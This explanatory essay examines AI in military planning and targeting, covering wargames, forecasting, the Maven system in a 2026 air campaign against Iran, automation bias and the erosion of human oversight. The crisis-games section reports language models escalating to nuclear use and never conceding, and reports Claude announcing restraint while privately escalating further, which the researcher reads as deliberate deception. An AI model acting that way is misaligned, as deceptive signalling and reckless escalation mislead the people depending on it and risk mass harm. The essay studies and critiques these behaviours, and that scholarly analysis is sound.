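The second War College exercise, on July 18, suggests a more practical danger. Early in a Pacific wargame, a team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team based its thinking on it. When the players noticed the problem half an hour into the game, one of them still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. A bad plan from a human adviser might have anchored them in the same way, and one team's experience is not enough to tell whether using a machine made the anchoring worse.

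### Crisis games

In crisis games, language models play national leaders and must decide how much risk to accept. *AI Arms and Influence* recounts two 2024 studies that raised early concerns. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis game. The models were also very sensitive to the scenario's framing.

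In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could announce restraint while attacking. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and disclosed the accident only to that model.

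Signals and actions matched about 70 percent of the time. Claude matched them 84 percent of the time when stakes were low, which earned its opponents' trust. Once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. Payne reads this as deliberate deception. In the passage he quotes from its private reasoning, Claude explains why it escalated, but not why it had signalled something milder. Some of the gap could be inconsistency, though random inconsistency would probably not have become so one-sided as the stakes rose.

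Deadlines reversed the results. The table gives each model's wins and losses against the other two.

| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was passive and rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with one. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. However, GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline against rivals. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the story.

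Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's action to that level, from a final nuclear warning in one game and from a large nuclear campaign in the other.

The game offered eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model used any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have contributed. Games ended in a knockout or went to whichever side was ahead at the finish, so a losing player had little to gain from compromise.

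In 2021 Payne had argued that machines lack the bodies and emotions that shape human strategy, for better and for worse. The absence of concessions in his games fits that view. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared nuclear war. Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. However, Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show that the models made no concessions because they lacked fear. The models also bluffed, guessed at their rivals' beliefs and protected their reputations. If they did so without emotion, those parts of strategy do not depend on it.

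### Forecasting

Tests of prediction are easier to interpret because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead in spring 2025 was 20 points.

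This is good evidence that AI can now match skilled people at prediction, which is one part of a commander's work. It supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's premise about prediction. But people still wrote the questions, and the evidence shows little about AI's judgment.

Prediction is harder when an enemy is trying to mislead the forecaster. In one of Payne's games, Gemini correctly identified the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but gave it too little weight and forecast another threat. The accident rule then turned GPT-5.2's move into all-out nuclear war, which ended the game.

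### What simulations leave out

Nobody dies in a simulation, so a wargame may not show how a language model would act in a real war. Human players have the same problem, since they take risks in wargames that they might refuse in a real war. But an army can compare an officer's play with that officer's record in command, and no language model has a comparable public record.

Deception is also milder in these tests than in war. Payne's models could lie about their intentions, but they could not build dummy tanks or feed the other side false radio traffic. MA-Bench's packets contain unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures, but no enemy adapts them to fool a particular reader. Even so, when models listed the known facts, they made 44 percent of the mistakes that the experts had flagged in advance. A typical mistake is treating an unconfirmed report as fact, which an enemy could exploit.

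There is also no agreed measure of good strategy. The Air Force counted workable options, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted the items that a sound analysis should contain, and Payne counted wins. A plan could do well on all three and still fail to achieve a political aim without unacceptable losses. Historians disagree about whether leaders managed that even in wars that ended decades ago, so testers have no agreed correct answers against which to grade a human or AI strategist.

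## What happens when commanders and staffs use AI

### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States used AI on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, its 38-day air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. US Central Command ran the campaign with the help of Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that shows intelligence, targets and available weapons on one map. Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven.

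Central Command's Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts check the labels. An operator can then compare aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system can also rank targets by strategic importance and produce new lists after each round of damage reports.

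Accounts of Claude's role differ. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) says that Claude does not recommend targets directly and mostly helps Maven's other parts work together. A source familiar with the model's military uses told CBS News that Claude mainly sifts and summarises intelligence reports. Some of the disagreement probably comes from treating Claude and Maven as one system, although Maven was detecting targets years before it included a language model.

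Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. That describes how fast the software handles data, but he did not say how long a person spent on each target. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, infers from the pace of the campaign that human deliberation had almost vanished.

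The pace of targeting alone doesn't show how much time people spent on each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, and staff had chosen many of them before the war. CSIS reports that in US Army exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people split 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, each would get 24 hours. Central Command has not published how many people reviewed the targets.

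The Pentagon has said more about how much its staffs used Maven than about what they got from it. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, but that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war.

### Targets and the campaign plan

Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes six steps between a commander's request and an air strike:

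1. The commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, along with a no-strike list of places such as schools.
3. A specialist matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of strikes.
5. Strategy and plans staff turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for units.

Maven mostly helps with steps two and three, and with assessing damage afterwards. Staff design the campaign in step five, and the president sets its political aims. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can also draft possible courses of action, so AI may have contributed to step five. There is no public example of it doing so in this war.

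Joshi sees "operational excellence" in the campaign but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. On March 11, when American forces had hit about 5,500 targets, President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". They went on to hit 13,000. Software that finds targets well can keep supplying them, but someone still has to decide whether hitting them helps achieve the aims of the war.

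The war also exposed a weakness in operational planning. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it had shown the need to plan using a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). A missile fired at a minor target in the first week is not available in the sixth. AI could probably help planners manage these stocks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that similar software could speed up ammunition supply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties, if units stopped keeping the necessary data in slides and private spreadsheets. A commander would still have to judge which targets justify running short of munitions later.

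Target selection requires its own judgments, though. To rank a radar station above a missile battery by "strategic importance", somebody has to decide what makes a target important.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the campaign, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers (Stewart and Zengerle, Reuters, 2026). A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were responsible, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

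The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. The school building had belonged to the Iranian base next door until a fence separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019. According to The Decoder, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*, investigators blamed computer systems that did not share data and the failure to see the analyst's note.

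It is not established whether Maven or Claude selected the school, ranked it or affected how carefully anyone checked it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others who blamed human analysts and thought the site had probably come from a target list built up over decades. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or found the school online. That is plausible, but Central Command had AI that could compare images, and it is unclear whether anyone asked it to.

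Defense One argues that the pace of targeting overwhelmed the military's ability to verify its data. But the military had more than six years after the 2019 note to correct the entry and did not. A slower campaign would have left time for another review, but a reviewer with the same old data would have had little reason to doubt it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) claims more cautiously that AI can amplify faulty intelligence it did not create. If a few entries in a target database are wrong, an army that strikes a thousand targets in a day will hit more of the wrong ones before anyone notices than a slower army would.

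An official account may settle some of this, but as of July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings (Associated Press, 2026). In September, experts commissioned by the UN's human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections.

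AI has a clearer connection to an earlier strike. In 2019, during the raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the occupants as farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The commander decided to attack, but might never have considered it if Maven had not detected the vehicle.

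### King's interviews in military headquarters

Before the war on Iran, Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, argued in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) that AI would not replace commanders. For the book, he interviewed people in the armed forces, government and technology companies, mainly in the United States, Britain and Israel. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* counts 123 interviewees, while the political scientist Sarah Kreps, in an endorsement of the book, counts 126 interviews, possibly because a few people gave more than one.

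King finds that armed forces use AI to process data for planning, targeting and cyber operations, and that people still interpret the results. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* highlights King's comparison of AI planning tools to a digital map, which can transform how a staff works without replacing the commander.

Armed forces are bringing civilian technologists into headquarters to work beside military staff, because the software needs constant adjustment to the data and the mission. This gives people outside the chain of command some influence over what commanders see. For example, an engineer who changes how software ranks targets could change which ones a commander considers. Armed forces also come to depend on suppliers. CSIS reports that when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, a senior official admitted that the department had been "single-threaded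 on one vendor" and could not easily switch to other models on classified networks.

Interviews are good evidence of how people worked with the systems they had, but weaker evidence of what later systems will be able to do. Interviewees may also have had reasons to stress human control, since officers are legally responsible for attacks and companies want to reassure their customers. King cites the philosopher David Hume to warn against assuming that AI's recent progress will continue. The same warning applies to King's own forecast, which assumes that AI's recent limits will continue.

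Epic Fury fits King's account as far as the public evidence goes. But people who spoke to Albergotti said Palantir expects language models to do more of the planning, and perhaps eventually to suggest strategies or make targeting decisions themselves. King's finding about technologists may hold true for longer than the forecast about commanders, because even an AI able to plan a whole campaign would need people to connect it to an army's data and fix it when it broke.

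### Automation bias

A human decision protects against machine error only if the human sometimes disagrees with the machine. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kane and Chaudhry worry particularly about language models, because articulate recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer to them.

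Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this kind of deference in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly too reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. If the pattern holds for officers, a short introductory course might lead some of them to trust AI too much. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so they did not show what a course would do. Their participants were also members of the public, making decisions with no lives at stake.

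In March 2003, a US Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the battery crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. Automation bias was only part of the problem. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed and the battery lacked full communications, so its crew had few other ways to check the software's classification.

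There is little experimental evidence on how serving officers use AI. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, has surveyed officers about which AI systems they would trust, but their answers may not predict how they would act on bad advice. The case of the War College player who deferred to a faulty AI plan is only an anecdote. A useful experiment would give officers both sound and faulty plans under time pressure, and label some as a human's work and others as a machine's. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public.

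### Loss of skill

Commanders could also lose the ability to notice a bad plan if software does most of their planning. No study seems to have measured this in commanders. It would be hard to measure because few officers command in a major war even once, so there is no steady record of their performance before and after they start using AI.

The evidence comes from other professions. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Working without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

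Pilots may be a closer comparison, because they supervise automation for long periods and must take over when it fails. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their manual control was mostly intact, though a little rusty. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and working out what to do next. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation flew seemed to retain more of these skills. If commanders are similar, using AI may do less harm than letting their attention wander while it works. But a commander's problem may change completely in an afternoon, unlike a flight to a known destination, so the comparison is a better reason to worry about skill loss than a basis for estimating its size.

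### The AI commander problem

James Johnson argues in *The AI Commander Problem* (2022) that AI could become a strategic actor in practice even while humans formally remain in command. This could happen without any government deciding to delegate authority. A commander might accept a machine's recommendations because they are usually right and time is short. After a hundred good recommendations, overruling the machine starts to look reckless, and the commander may have to explain the decision to a superior. Eventually the commander might do little more than approve what the machine recommends.

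Suppose software recommends sending the reserve brigade south. Formally, this is decision support, because the commander can refuse. But a commander who has no time to examine the forecast and doesn't know how heavily the software weighted the port has little basis for refusing. In practice, the commander may be delegating the decision to the software while still taking all the blame for it.

This is hard to detect from the outside. A commander who approves 98 percent of recommendations may have a very accurate system or may have stopped checking. Trainers could find out by planting errors in an exercise. If 50 of 1,000 recommended targets are faulty and the staff approve 985, they have caught at most 15 of the 50. Measurements like this would show how far Johnson's warning about psychology and incentives applies to a particular headquarters.

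### The officers' debate

Writers in military journals disagree about what officers should do. One fear is that AI will stop officers from developing intuition. If intuition grows mainly through practice, as Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue, a captain who spends ten years approving plans made by AI may become a general with very little experience of making them. An army would discover this problem late and could not fix it quickly.

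Another fear is that AI will weaken mission command, in which subordinates decide how to fulfil the commander's intent. Maven gives users a shared, live view of the battlefield, so a general can see what a company is doing and may be tempted to direct it. Some generals did this with earlier technology. In 2009 the writer P. W. Singer described "tactical generals", including a four-star general who watched hours of drone video and personally chose the size of bomb for one building. But a shared view could also help a captain act without waiting for orders. Whether AI centralises command probably depends more on the habits of senior officers than on the software.

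Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer argued in 2025 that armed forces should rebuild their staffs around AI agents. The modern staff system dates from Napoleon's time, and smaller staffs with agents could plan faster and be harder for an enemy to find. Officers would then need to learn to direct the agents and question their work. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that officers will lose skills if directing AI is good practice for command. It may not be, because a person can get very good at instructing software without learning to recognise when an enemy is bluffing.

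Stanley offers a third view, that people and machines can check each other. In conference remarks reported by Breaking Defense, Stanley said that both make mistakes alone, and that the best team would combine a machine's fast data processing with a human's sense of context. They can catch each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. At Minab, software and reviewers relying on the same outdated database could have made the same mistake.

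### Would planning first help?

One proposed remedy is for staffs to write their own plan before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested a version of this in *To Trust or to Think*, asking 199 people to make choices about the nutritional content of meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Designs that forced people to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's advice, reduced overreliance compared with showing them the advice and an explanation. They did not eliminate it, and people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

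The dislike matters because a tired staff will skip a step it finds annoying unless the commander insists on it. Planning first also takes time, and nobody could do it for each of a thousand targets in a day. It would be much more practical for a campaign plan, because staffs usually have days or weeks to write one and a bad starting assumption does the most damage there. Planning first might have helped the War College team. But a staff may also become attached to its own plan and dismiss better advice.

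A staff could reduce that danger by asking the AI to look for flaws in the staff's plan instead of writing a competing one. The officers would still have to decide what they were trying to achieve, and the AI might find problems they had missed. Armies could also run some exercises without the software to maintain officers' skills and check whether they have declined. Neither idea appears to have been tested in a controlled trial with commanders.

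Limiting how many targets each reviewer may approve in an hour would be a more useful safeguard for target lists, where there is no time to plan first. This would slow the campaign, so a commander would have to decide how much speed to give up for fewer mistakes.
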